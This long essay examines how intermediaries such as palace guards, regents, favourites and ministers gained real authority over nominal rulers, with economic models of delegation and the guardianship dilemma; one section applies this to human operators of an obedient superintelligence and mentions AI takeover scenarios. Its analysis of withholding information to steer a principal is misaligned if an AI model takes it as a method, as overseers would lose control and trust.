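# Intermediaries who usurp nominal rulers: palace guards, court eunuchs, mayors of the palace and the operators of an obedient superintelligence

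## Nominal rulers, real power and the people in between

Rulers have often kept their thrones and titles while people who served them made the decisions. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks, whose dynasty ended in the mid-eighth century, are a well-known example. According to Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne*, the king sat on his throne, listened to ambassadors and gave them answers as if they were his own, though others had suggested them to him or even forced them on him. The mayor of the palace, the chief officer of the court, held the real power. Einhard was a courtier of the family that had dethroned these kings, so he had a motive for making them look helpless.

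Historians tell similar stories about the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, and the eunuchs who served the Han and Ming emperors of China. The stories differ considerably in how these servants gained power and how much they held. People may one day command an AI system far more capable than themselves, and the stories also bear on whether those who pass on the commands could end up in charge.

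In this report, a *nominal ruler* is the person or body in whose name orders are given, whether or not that person or body decides them. Even a king who reads every paper and settles every question himself is a nominal ruler. An *intermediary* is anyone who passes on a ruler's orders, or through whom information or people reach the ruler. Ministers, generals, secretaries, doorkeepers, doctors and spouses are all intermediaries.

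The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. It gives the example of a company in which shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose. It adds that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Formal and real authority can therefore lie with different people even in a healthy organisation, so a gap between them does not prove that anyone has usurped power.

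### Four degrees of an intermediary's power

Intermediaries can hold a little of a ruler's real authority or nearly all of it. This range can be divided into four degrees, each of which needs a different test.

The mildest form is influence over a decision, in which an adviser argues for a course of action and the ruler adopts it. Every ruler has advisers, and influence alone does not shift real authority. An adviser who wants to change an order still has to persuade the ruler to change it. An adviser has only influence if the ruler can reject the advice, or dismiss the adviser, and still learn what he needs to know from someone else.

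*Gatekeeping*, or deciding which people, papers and facts reach the ruler, is a stronger position. A gatekeeper does not have to argue for anything, because a ruler who never hears of a famine will not send grain. The relevant questions are whether anybody can get a message to the ruler without the gatekeeper's consent, and whether the ruler would find out if the gatekeeper withheld one.

Edith Wilson, the wife of the American president Woodrow Wilson, was a gatekeeper in this sense after a massive stroke paralysed him on 2 October 1919. She chose which visitors he admitted and which papers he saw, and she hid the severity of his condition from the cabinet and the press. According to the Miller Center's *Edith Wilson*, he had almost no contact with anyone outside his circle of family and doctors until January 1920, and he did not meet his cabinet until April. She maintained in her memoirs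 that she had made no decisions on public affairs except what was important and when to put it to her husband, which is a large exception. The Miller Center accepts that she never intended to usurp his power, but concludes that she made political decisions without meaning to when she turned visitors away and sorted the issues.

Some intermediaries go beyond gatekeeping and decide in the ruler's name, supplying the content of orders that carry the ruler's seal or signature. The test is whether the intermediary could change an order without the ruler noticing. Ike Hoover, a White House usher whose recollections appear in PBS's *Edith Bolling Galt Wilson*, remembered that the president heard only the papers his wife thought he should hear, and that word of his decisions came back "through the same channels". Because both the papers and the decisions passed through her, an official outside the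 sickroom had no independent way of checking that a decision was the president's own. She could have altered one, but that does not show that she did, and PBS judges the charge of usurpation exaggerated. The test measures the opportunities a position gives, which in the winter of 1919 would have been the same for a scrupulous person as for an unscrupulous one.

A ruler may also notice that an intermediary is deciding for him and be unable to stop it. The Merovingian king presumably knew that the words he spoke to ambassadors were not his own. The test in such a case is whether the ruler can countermand the intermediary's order and be obeyed.

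The highest degree is choosing or removing the ruler. A ruler can dismiss most of his servants at will. An intermediary has reached this degree when the ruler can't dismiss him, or when he can depose the ruler and pick the next one. He doesn't have to pass through the lower degrees first. A guard commander who never sees a state paper may be able to kill an emperor. A secretary may decide a great deal for years, yet the ruler can still dismiss him at any time.

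### Usurpation and the arrangements that resemble it

*Usurpation by an intermediary* means a lasting transfer of real authority to an intermediary against the ruler's interest. The ruler may stay on the throne, make way for a more convenient successor, or eventually lose the throne to the intermediary. Several other arrangements are superficially similar, and each includes borderline cases.

Lawful delegation is the most common arrangement. The ruler or the law assigns an intermediary a defined share of the work, on known terms, and can take it back. The quarrel that ended Otto von Bismarck's career shows how close this can come to gatekeeping. A Prussian order of 1852 had regulated relations between the minister-president, who headed the cabinet, and the other ministers. In March 1890 Kaiser Wilhelm II told Bismarck to draw up a decree annulling it. Bismarck replied in *Bismarck’s Letter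 of Resignation (March 18, 1890)* that if each minister could get instructions from the monarch without first reaching an understanding with his colleagues, the cabinet could have no uniform policy, and nobody could take constitutional responsibility for it.

That is a respectable argument. It also protected Bismarck's control over how other ministers dealt with their king, and the letter's modern editors believe that he had been hoping to provoke a domestic crisis that would make him indispensable. The case falls on the side of delegation because, when Wilhelm insisted, Bismarck asked for his discharge and left office, even though he was the most powerful minister in Europe.

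A regent is supposed to govern only until the ruler is old enough, but Huo Guang kept governing Han China after that point. When Emperor Wu died in 87 BC, he left the throne to a boy of eight, Emperor Zhao, and Huo, a palace aide, became the leading regent. Huo went on directing the government after Zhao grew up. The young emperor seems to have trusted him. When rivals accused Huo of treason in 80 BC, Zhao refused to act on the charge. After Zhao died in 74 BC at 21, Huo put a prince on the throne and removed him within a month for misconduct, under an edict from the empress dowager, who was Huo's granddaughter. Huo then installed the next emperor, Xuan.

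In 73 BC Huo offered to return all authority to Xuan, who declined and ordered that important business go to Huo first. It is hard to know how freely Xuan declined, because he had seen what happened to his predecessor the year before and reportedly felt Huo's presence like a thorn in his back. By the test of dismissal, Huo was no longer a regent by then. It is more open to dispute whether he acted against the emperors' interests, since he governed well enough for later generations to admire him and never took the throne. Xuan stripped the Huo family of its power only after Huo died in 68 BC, and executed them two years later, when they plotted to depose him.

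A coup by outsiders differs from usurpation in where the power comes from. In December 945 Ahmad ibn Buya, the youngest of three brothers who had conquered much of Iran, entered Baghdad without a fight. He kept the Abbasid caliph, the nominal head of an Islamic empire that was breaking up, and took from him the office of chief emir, which formally made him the caliph's servant. The caliphs had already lost their power to that office. In 936, as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Buyids* recounts, the destitute caliph al-Radi had given in to a provincial governor, Ibn Ra'iq, and handed him the administration of the whole empire. The historian Miskawayh, who lived in the same century, called this a fatal turning point, because a military leader now received all the revenues and controlled even the caliph's expenses.

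Ibn Ra'iq, who held a governorship under the caliph and used it to extort the rest of his power, comes fairly close to a usurping intermediary. Ahmad had also held a place of sorts in the caliph's system, since his eldest brother had sought official recognition as a governor. But he had fought an earlier chief emir in battle, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Moʿezz-al-Dawla, Abu’l-Ḥosayn*, and his new title mattered little compared with his brothers' armies. He received the office because he already held the city, whereas a usurping intermediary gets his power from the post itself.

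Finally, some rulers would rather not govern. Philip III of Spain, who reigned from 1598 to 1621, had many ministers and institutions send their papers to his favourite, the Duke of Lerma, who then discussed them with the king. The royal councils could begin debating only after Lerma had conveyed the king's orders. Philip kept the right of final decision, sometimes backed policies that Lerma opposed, and in 1618 ordered him to leave the court, though critics called the king a puppet. *The Court and Councils of Philip III of Spain* attributes real power to an administration of independent, professional councillors and describes Lerma as a courtier intent on enriching his family, with hardly any interest in policy.

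These two accounts disagree about how much Lerma mattered, but in both Philip could take back the power he had lent, so Lerma was not a usurper. When a ruler is reluctant to govern, though, nobody, including the ruler, can be sure that he could take power back until he tries. A king who has left the papers to someone else for twenty years may no longer know which officials would obey him.

### The principal-agent problem

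Economists call the difficulty that all these rulers faced the *principal-agent problem*. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for her, but the agent knows more about the matter than she does and wants something different. Suppose a king sends a general to hold a distant frontier, and the general writes back asking for ten thousand more men. He may need them, but he may also like commanding a bigger army. The king cannot tell from the letter, and if he refuses he may lose the province.

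The trouble arises only when both conditions hold. If the king could see the frontier, he would catch the exaggeration and overrule the general. If the general cared only about the king's interest, the king's ignorance would do little harm, because the general would ask for what the king would have wanted to send had he known the facts. Aghion and Tirole trace the gap between formal and real authority to the same imbalance of information. They argue that a principal who can always reverse a subordinate's decision will not do so if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart.

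Most principal-agent problems never turn into usurpation. A minister steers contracts to his cousins and the king loses some money, but the king can still replace him when he finds out. Economists usually study losses of this kind and the contracts and inspections that limit them. Usurpation requires the agent to undermine the ruler's remedies, for instance by becoming the ruler's only source of news about the agent's conduct, or by filling the posts that could check him with allies. Huo Guang's sons-in-law held high military commands, which made him harder to dismiss than an ordinary minister. A ruler in that position may already know that his agent is disloyal, and more information will not help him much.

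### The case of an obedient superintelligence

The AI version of the problem assumes an obedient *superintelligence*, an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. *Commanders*, who may be one person or the members of some body, have the right to give it orders. *Operators* stand between the commanders and the system and relay, carry out or check those orders. (Some AI companies use "operator" to mean a business that deploys a model.) The commanders correspond to the nominal ruler and the operators to the intermediary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list of possible futures from a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology, includes a similar arrangement in which humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth, with good or bad results depending on who controls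 it. The list also includes a future in which AI takes control. Obedience is an assumption here, because nobody has built a superintelligence or knows whether one would do as its commanders told it. The assumption makes it possible to ask which humans would hold real authority over the system, a question that would remain even if engineers had fully solved obedience.

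## Why control of access and information becomes control of decisions

Even a ruler with the undisputed right to decide everything has to learn about the world from other people. The German jurist Carl Schmitt built a general argument on this fact in a short 1954 dialogue. In the 2007 Russian translation, *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* ("Conversation on power and on access to the ruler"), a young man asks the questions and Schmitt answers under his own initials.

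Schmitt's argument starts from the ruler's human limits. The most terrifying ruler still has to eat and sleep, and he sometimes falls ill. He has to base his decisions on a constant stream of reports, proposals and guesses, some true and some false, and the cleverest man can take in only a small fraction of them. So even the most absolute monarch depends on his advisers. Schmitt concludes that anyone who reports to the ruler already has a share in his power, whether that person is a minister who countersigns documents or someone who has found a way to speak to him privately.

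Schmitt calls the space these intermediaries occupy the antechamber of power, and the way through it the corridor. Ministers and ambassadors wait there beside confessors, doctors, secretaries, valets and mistresses. The young man in Schmitt's dialogue adds the example of a few friends who govern the world from a paralysed man's bedside. Edith Wilson's critics accused her of doing roughly this.

Some rulers resented this dependence and sought other informants, but then they depended on those. The caliph Harun al-Rashid is supposed to have visited the taverns of Baghdad in disguise at night to hear the truth, and Schmitt wonders what he can have learned from such a doubtful source. Frederick the Great of Prussia grew so distrustful that he spoke openly only to his valet, Fredersdorf, who stayed loyal but became influential. In Schiller's play *Don Carlos*, the king's confessor and the Duke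 of Alba control access to Philip II until the king allows the Marquis of Posa to come in at any time. The confessor whispers to Alba that their day is over. Posa's access leads to his death, and nobody can know what he would have done to the confessor and Alba if he had kept it.

Schmitt adds that the problem gets worse as power becomes more concentrated. When more matters go up to one person, more people have reason to reach him, but he has no more time to see them. Control of access to him becomes more valuable, and people fight over it more fiercely and more quietly. The corridor lifts the ruler into a "stratosphere" where he can reach only the people who indirectly rule him and loses touch with everyone he is supposed to govern. The young man objects that a sensible constitution could prevent many of the abuses. Schmitt agrees that it can and should, but says no institution could abolish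 the antechamber altogether, because a small one forms wherever some people have power over others.

The ruler can keep full formal authority throughout. Jean Bodin, the French theorist of sovereignty, defined sovereign power as indivisible. *In the Antechamber of Power* (2022), which traces the theme from Schiller to Schmitt, argues that the ruler's private chamber nevertheless divides into further rooms, occupied by counsellors, bureaucrats and clerks.

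### Schmitt's motive and his critics

Schmitt had served the Nazi regime, and after the war he had good reason to stress how little access he had had. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power. A Reflection on the Political*, traces the dialogue to Schmitt's interrogations at Nuremberg and reads it partly as a defence against the charge of involvement in National Socialism. The dialogue names Stalin and Roosevelt as men of enormous power and never mentions Hitler. At the start, the young man asks Schmitt whether he has any power, and Schmitt replies that he belongs to the powerless.

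That was more or less true, but Schmitt had made a great effort to get close to Hitler, as Pyta and Voigt (2022) describe in *Zugang zum Machthaber*, a collection of historical studies on access to rulers. He went through second-rank figures such as Hans Frank, who could not bring him to Hitler, and Hitler openly despised academics who approached him with learned treatises.

Schmitt's motive casts more doubt on some parts of his argument than on others. Late in the dialogue he describes power as an independent reality, stronger than the will, goodness or malice of whoever holds it. That part deserves suspicion, because a man in his position had an obvious use for a theory in which nobody is quite responsible. His point about reports doesn't depend on trusting him, since anyone can check that rulers sleep and can't read everything. It was also an awkward point for a man with his past to make,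 because it implies that if he had gained access to Hitler, he would have shared in Hitler's power.

The historical evidence on the claim about isolation is mixed. Pyta and Voigt propose that an entourage can steer a ruler only where access to him is confined to a few places. Kaiser Wilhelm II had great formal powers and travelled constantly, on his yacht and between his friends' estates. He heard so many conflicting views that most left only a brief impression. His major interventions tended to come in late autumn and winter, when he was at his palaces in Berlin and Potsdam and regularly met state officeholders. He depended on the people around him, but for much of the year no single group controlled access to him.

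His grandfather, Wilhelm I, exchanged nearly 5,800 letters with his wife Augusta and deliberately consulted her about politics. Yet he did not follow her advice over the war with France in 1870 or over accepting the imperial crown in 1871, so access like hers can evidently bring only a small share in power. Bismarck spent weeks at a time on remote estates and still kept his hold on the central decisions in Berlin. His son and son-in-law kept unwelcome visitors away, but they worked for him.

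Grimaldi objects on more philosophical grounds that Schmitt treats all power as domination, a fixed relation between a master and his inferiors. He compares the ruler and his antechamber to the master and servant in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. The master gets what he wants only through the servant's work, so he comes to depend on the servant, who gains independence through that work. For Grimaldi, domination is only one way of exercising power. He argues that every political order has leaders, a people and intermediaries, but that in a democracy they can deal with one another as equals. He recommends dividing responsibilities and opening several channels between the leaders and the people, but concedes that somebody must still make the final decision.

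This answers the claim about isolation better than the claim about dependence. If citizens can reach their president through the press, the courts and their local representative, no single secretary can cut her off. But she still can't verify most of what she hears, even if she treats her informants as equals.

### Amateurs and experts

A valet has influence because he is in the room. Officials have another source of power, their knowledge, which the sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, described long before Schmitt's dialogue. Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* (1968) that a political master dealing with trained officials is always a "dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a hereditary monarch, an elected president, a parliament, an aristocratic council or a whole people able to vote in referendums.

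Officials widen the gap by keeping secrets. Diplomats and soldiers need some secrecy, but Weber thought that bureaucracies defended it fanatically far beyond those fields, and that they preferred a poorly informed parliament because it was a powerless one. He also thought an absolute monarch was in one respect weaker than a constitutional king, who can use public criticism to check his officials. The absolute monarch learns what his officials are doing only from the officials themselves. This is close to Schmitt's view, but Weber's reason applies specifically to rulers who silence everybody else.

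Frederick the Great issued angry decrees for the abolition of serfdom, but according to Weber the administration ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials could block the king's policy without deceiving him or changing his mind. Intermediaries can therefore take real authority either by shaping what the ruler hears or by choosing which of his orders to carry out.

Rulers looked for ways to use experts without ceding power to them. One method was the standing council, in which the responsible official presented a case, colleagues gave their reasoned opinions and the ruler approved or rejected the result. In Weber's words, the ruler "keeps one expert in check by others". Governments dropped this cumbersome procedure when they needed quick decisions under a single head. Weber also observed that earlier councils of elders, which stayed while rulers changed, had often usurped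 power themselves. He cites the Roman Senate, which sat permanently beside magistrates new to their posts.

### A model of who decides

Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model of the link between information and real authority. A principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. They have at least three to choose from, which all look the same at first. Each would bring the principal a certain profit and the agent a certain private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. Doing nothing brings both zero. Some projects are bad enough that neither party would pick a project without knowing more about it.

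The two then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Whoever fails learns nothing. Either can raise the chance of success by working harder, at an increasing cost. The principal has the formal right to choose throughout, and three things can happen:

- With probability E, the principal is informed. She picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends.
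- With probability (1 − E)e, she is uninformed and the agent is informed. He recommends the project that he likes best. She can't compare it with the others, but she expects to make something from it, which is better than nothing and better than a guess. She approves it, and so the agent has decided in practice.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither of them knows anything and no project goes ahead.

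Now suppose a capable agent has e = 0.9 and the principal gradually stops following the business, so E falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chooses | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Agent chooses in practice | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| No project | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The agent's share rises from 0.36 to 0.81, although he is no better informed and no one has changed the rules or disobeyed an order. He now chooses 89 per cent of the projects that go ahead, up from 37.5 per cent.

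How much the principal loses by withdrawing from business depends on how closely her aims match the agent's. Aghion and Tirole measure this with α, the fraction of her best possible profit that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. If α is 0.8, withdrawing lowers her expected profit from 0.888 of the maximum to 0.748, before counting the burden of her own effort. If α is only 0.2, it falls from 0.672 to 0.262. Withdrawing does her much more harm in the second case, even though the formal arrangements are the same.

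### Why a ruler may be glad to let go

Many rulers would accept the first case, with α at 0.8, in which the principal loses 0.14 of her maximum profit but gets back most of her working day.

Stepping back may be even better for the principal than the example suggests, because the example keeps the agent's knowledge fixed, while in the full model it responds to hers. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him has little reason to study the projects, so he works harder when she interferes less. Suppose that her close attention at E = 0.6 had discouraged him so much that e was only 0.5. Her expected profit would then have been 0.76 of the maximum. If she steps back to E = 0.1 and he responds by raising e to 0.9, it is 0.748. She loses almost nothing, and he now makes most of the decisions.

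A principal with time on her hands will find it hard to keep a promise not to meddle. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a principal with many subordinates, the best arrangement always leaves her overloaded, because overload makes the promise believable. A promise to take time off would not be believable, since she could always go back to work. Urgency also helps the agent, because a principal who can investigate only after he has made a proposal checks it less thoroughly when time is short. An agent with a self-serving project may therefore want to submit it late, although the lateness could itself make her suspicious.

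The case for loose supervision applies to work in which the hard part is finding a good plan. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking makes people behave better. A ruler usually needs both kinds of service from the same person. He wants his chief minister to show initiative over the harvest but none over the succession, and the freedom that helps the minister manage the harvest makes it harder to notice what he is doing about the succession.

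### What turns this into usurpation

An agent who decides 81 per cent of the time is a usurper only if his aims differ from the ruler's and she cannot take the power back.

Differing aims affect what the agent tells the principal as well as what he recommends. If he shares preliminary knowledge that would make her own investigation easier, she is more likely to become informed and choose her own favourite project, from which he can expect only a fraction, β, of his best possible benefit. If he keeps quiet, he gets his own favourite whenever he is informed and she is not. In the model, he gains by silence whenever β is less than e, the probability that he is informed. A very well-informed agent therefore volunteers what he knows only if his aims are very close to hers. If e is 0.9, for example, he keeps quiet unless he can expect her favourite to give him at least nine-tenths of what he would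 get from his own.

In the basic model, the principal sets E herself by deciding how hard to work. An agent who withholds information lowers E, and a gatekeeper who also controls her other sources can lower it much further. Sejanus, the guard commander who handled much of the emperor Tiberius's correspondence, was in this position, as were the eunuchs who processed documents for some Ming emperors.

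But information alone gives an openly hostile agent little power. The principal approves his proposals because she expects to gain from them. If she believed he was working against her, she would do better to refuse everything. Aghion and Tirole also point out that when some possible projects would harm her, an ignorant principal can sometimes withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules those projects out. A usurper therefore has to seem loyal, or be able to act without the ruler's approval, for example by writing the orders himself or by threatening her.

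Taking the power back may also hurt the ruler. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who may start a project without permission and a principal who can stop it later, but only by accepting a fixed loss. She intervenes only when the project would hurt her more than stopping it would. They compare this with a president whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. Unlike their agent, a usurping intermediary can increase the loss from intervening, and he tries to do so until the ruler will not or cannot bear it, whatever is at stake.

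Being indispensable does not by itself give an intermediary control of decisions. Weber observed that slaves were indispensable wherever free people shunned work, yet this gave them no power. A monarch with a modern bureaucracy could replace an uncooperative official fairly easily because ambitious juniors were always waiting for promotion, and officials without property could seldom risk losing their posts. The officials who could block him completely and permanently came from a class whose support he thought he needed.

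Even the most powerful minister in such a system might have little personal hold on it. During his long tenure, Bismarck had made his fellow ministers wholly dependent on him, yet when he resigned he was surprised to see them calmly carry on with their work. They had depended on whoever held the top office. A minister whose subordinates owed their land or pay to him personally would have been much harder to remove.

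## The Praetorian Guard: protectors who can kill the ruler

The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, had no land or followers of its own. The emperor paid it, and he appointed and could dismiss the prefect who commanded it. Formally, it depended on him as completely as Bismarck's ministers depended on Bismarck. But its soldiers could kill him, because they carried swords in his palace.

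Augustus, the first emperor, created the Guard in 27 BC. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Praetorian Guard*, he appointed two prefects to command it in 2 BC, which made it harder for one man to turn it against him. Estimates of its strength at different dates range from 4,500 to 16,000 men. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, it nominally had 10,000 from the 190s, when the evidence improves. Until the 190s, most guardsmen were Italians. By the usual estimate, they earned about three times as much as legionaries and served for 16 years rather than about 25. Almost every new emperor also gave them a *donative*, a gift of cash.

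The Guard dominated Rome because the legions were far away on the frontiers. The city's only other sizeable forces were the urban cohorts, who acted as police, and the night-watch, mostly former slaves, who put out fires and patrolled the streets.

### Sejanus and the emperor on Capri

Under Tiberius, who succeeded Augustus in AD 14, Sejanus soon became the Guard's only prefect. The Guard's cohorts lived in scattered quarters until he moved them into one camp on the edge of Rome, in AD 20 or 23. In Tacitus's *Annals*, written about ninety years later, Sejanus argues that scattered troops grow unruly, that they are more help in an emergency if they are together, and that they behave better away from the temptations of the city. Tacitus thought Sejanus wanted the men to receive their orders all at once, to gain confidence from their own numbers and to frighten everybody else. Both explanations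 may be right, since having the Guard in one place made it more useful to an emperor facing a riot as well as to a prefect attempting a coup.

Sejanus also wanted Tiberius out of Rome. If the emperor lived in the country, visitors would have to go through Sejanus, and so would most of the emperor's letters, because soldiers carried them. Tiberius left in AD 26 and settled on the island of Capri the following year. Tacitus followed most earlier historians in holding Sejanus responsible, but he had doubts because Tiberius stayed away for another six years after Sejanus died.

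Cassius Dio writes in his *Roman History* that by about AD 30 Sejanus, the Guard's prefect, had won over the entire force. Tiberius's companions told Sejanus everything the emperor said or did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing. Senators looked up to Sejanus as though he were emperor. Tiberius still had the right to dismiss him, but neither man could know whom the soldiers would obey if Tiberius tried.

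News still reached Capri. According to the Jewish historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law, Antonia, sent a warning by a trusted slave. In October AD 31 Tiberius secretly gave another officer, Macro, command of the Guard and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. Tacitus's account of that day has not survived, so historians rely mainly on Cassius Dio, who wrote nearly two centuries later. In Dio's account, Macro took the commander of the night-watch into his confidence and at dawn met Sejanus outside the temple where the senators were gathering. Macro told him privately that the letter would grant Sejanus the tribunician power, one of an emperor's main legal powers. Sejanus hurried in, delighted. Macro then showed his commission to the guardsmen outside, promised them rewards from Tiberius and sent them back to their camp, and the night-watch took over their posts.

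In his long letter to the Senate, Tiberius dealt with other business, criticised Sejanus mildly, changed the subject, came back to him, and only at the end told the senators to keep him under guard. According to Cassius Dio, Tiberius did not order an execution outright because he feared a disturbance, and he had ships ready in case Sejanus seized the city and sailed against him. The Senate condemned Sejanus to death that same day.

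Sejanus had courted these soldiers for years, yet they returned to barracks when Macro came with a letter from Tiberius. They seem to have accepted that the emperor could choose their commander. Macro also promised them money and gave them no time to discuss it. According to Cassius Dio, they later burned and looted because they were angry that Tiberius had suspected them and trusted the night-watch more. If Josephus is right about Antonia, Tiberius recovered his authority because he had one source of information that Sejanus did not control. He could also use the night-watch, a humbler armed force, in the Guard's place.

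### What the soldiers charged for a throne

In January 41, officers of the Guard murdered Tiberius's successor, Caligula. While the Senate discussed doing without an emperor, soldiers found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace and took him to their camp. History Today's *The Year of the Four, Five, Six Roman Emperors* describes the soldiers as leaderless men who fell back on the system they knew. They also stood to lose their jobs, since a republic would not have needed an imperial bodyguard. Claudius promised them 15,000 sesterces each, about five years' pay, and the biographer Suetonius calls him the first emperor to buy his soldiers' loyalty. Claudius then reigned for 13 years without letting the Guard run his government.

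The Guard deserted Nero in 68, after one of its prefects promised it 30,000 sesterces a man in the name of Galba, a provincial governor who had rebelled. Galba refused to pay, saying that he chose his soldiers and did not buy them. In January 69 Otho, a disappointed ally of Galba, had about two dozen guardsmen carry him to their camp, where the rest accepted him as emperor. Soldiers beheaded Galba in the Forum the same day. Tacitus wrote in his *Histories* that even a small gift from the stingy old man would have won the Guard's loyalty.

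The most notorious sale came in 193. On the last night of 192, the prefect Laetus and others in the palace had murdered the emperor Commodus. The Guard as a body had no part in it. Herodian, in his *History of the Roman Empire*, says the conspirators wrapped the corpse in bed linen and had two slaves carry it past the drowsy sentries as if it were laundry. The conspirators then offered the throne to Pertinax, an elderly and respected general.

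According to Cassius Dio, who was a senator in Rome at the time, Pertinax promised the guardsmen 12,000 sesterces each but found only one million in the treasury. He sold Commodus's statues, horses and favourites to raise the money, and paid in full. But he had also told the soldiers that he meant to put right many distressing things, and they took this as a threat to their privileges. Later he claimed in the Senate that he had given them as much as Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus had. Guardsmen who were present knew this was false, because those emperors had given about 20,000.

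Laetus, who had not got what he wanted from the new emperor, Pertinax, began putting soldiers to death and pretended that Pertinax had ordered it. Two hundred guardsmen marched on the palace, and the doorkeepers let them in. Pertinax had cavalry and a night guard at hand who could probably have killed them all, but he went out to reason with them instead. They had already sheathed their swords when one man rushed at him. Pertinax was killed after reigning for 87 days.

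Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was in the Guard's camp, where Pertinax had sent him to restore order, and he now tried to get the throne. A rich senator named Didius Julianus came to the gate and bid against him, while soldiers carried the offers back and forth. When Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier, Julianus raised the bid by 5,000 at once, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. Julianus had also suggested to the soldiers that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax, so greed was not their only motive.

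The sources disagree about how the auction began and whether Julianus paid. Herodian says heralds announced from the camp wall that the empire was for sale, while Dio says two ambitious men started the bidding. *The Life of Didius Julianus*, from an often unreliable collection of imperial biographies, says Julianus paid 30,000, but Herodian says he broke his promise. His bid was high compared with earlier gifts, but not a record. The figure for Augustus comes from TheCollector's *The Day the Praetorians Sold the Roman Empire*.

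| Year | Occasion | Sesterces per guardsman |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Legacy of Augustus | 1,000 |
| 41 | Accession of Claudius | 15,000 |
| 68 | Promise in Galba's name | 30,000 (unpaid) |
| 161 | Accession of Marcus and Lucius | about 20,000 |
| 193 | Accession of Pertinax | 12,000 |
| 193 | Winning bid by Julianus | 25,000 |

If the Guard had between 5,000 and 10,000 men in 193, Julianus promised it a total of 125 to 250 million sesterces. Less than three months earlier, Pertinax had found one million in the treasury.

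Julianus lasted 66 days. Three frontier generals, each with three legions, refused to accept him, and one of them, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome from the Danube. Cassius Dio remembered that the senators could not help laughing at the city's defence, because the guardsmen had grown soft and the elephants threw off their drivers. Severus promised the Guard in a letter that it would not be harmed if it surrendered Pertinax's killers, and the guardsmen arrested them. The Senate condemned Julianus, and a soldier killed him in the palace.

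### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call the emperors' predicament the *guardianship dilemma*: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers who seize power also inherit the ruler's enemies, so the rulers in the greatest danger from outside, who need the strongest troops, do not necessarily have the most to fear from them.

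In their model a ruler hires a general and decides how strong to make his forces. Let s be their strength, which is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). It costs the general an amount c whether it succeeds or not. Afterwards an outside enemy of strength T attacks, and the general, if he is still in place, beats it with probability s/(s + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth b, and losing to either opponent is worth nothing. He stays loyal if

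b × s/(s + T) ≥ [s/(s + 1)] × [s/(s + T)] − c

Suppose his forces are four times as strong as the ruler's defences, serving is worth 0.25 to him, and staging a coup subtracts 0.3 from his payoff.

| | Weak enemy (T = 1) | Strong enemy (T = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the enemy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Value of staying loyal | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value of a coup | 0.34 | 0.02 |

He rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong. With these numbers the change comes at T = 3.3.

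A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup by keeping the general's forces small enough. Against the weak enemy, she would have to cut them from 4 to about 2.2, which lowers his chance of victory from 80 to 69 per cent. Coups occur in the model only when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler does not. If she is fairly sure the threat is large, she gives him strong forces, and he turns them on her if the threat proves small. If she expects a small threat, she gives him weaker forces, and he stays loyal but may be unable to deal with a large one.

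These results depend on the ruler controlling the general's resources, and on those resources being equally useful against her and the enemy. The Guard fits the model only in part. The legions dealt with most foreign enemies, so the guardsmen in Rome usually faced little foreign threat, and the model implies that emperors should have kept them weak. But McMahon and Slantchev assume a single general who wants to rule, whereas the two hundred men who killed Pertinax had no candidate ready, and the Guard could sell the throne and leave the buyer to face the frontier armies.

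The economists Besley and Robinson (2010), as summarised by McMahon and Slantchev, argue that a ruler who cannot credibly promise her soldiers enough pay to keep them loyal does best to have a smaller army than she needs. Pertinax had a similar problem with credibility. He paid his soldiers what he owed, but they did not believe he would let them keep their other privileges.

A guard can also bring down a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that capable armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to fight for the old one. The Guard abandoned both Nero and Julianus.

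A ruler can balance the guard with a separate force, as Tiberius did with the night-watch. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, according to research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. She warns that this may have drawbacks, and the Guard's riot in AD 31 was one.

### How many emperors did their guards kill?

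*Causes of Death Among the Caesars* (Retief and Cilliers, 2005) lists 77 Roman emperors who ruled between 27 BC and AD 476. Of these, 39 were murdered or executed, and only 25 died of natural causes. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, studied the emperors' deaths using methods that engineers use to study when machines fail. He found that 43 of the 69 emperors who ruled up to AD 395, or 62 per cent, died violently, a count that includes suicides and deaths in battle (Georgia Tech, 2020).

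Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021) reanalysed Saleh's data in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*. They found that the risk of a violent death was very high just after an emperor's accession, fell for about 13 years and then rose sharply. Emperors who inherited the throne tended to last longer. We would expect an early peak if guardsmen judged each new emperor by his donative, but we would expect much the same peak if generals or relatives got rid of weak newcomers. Survival curves don't show who killed the emperors.

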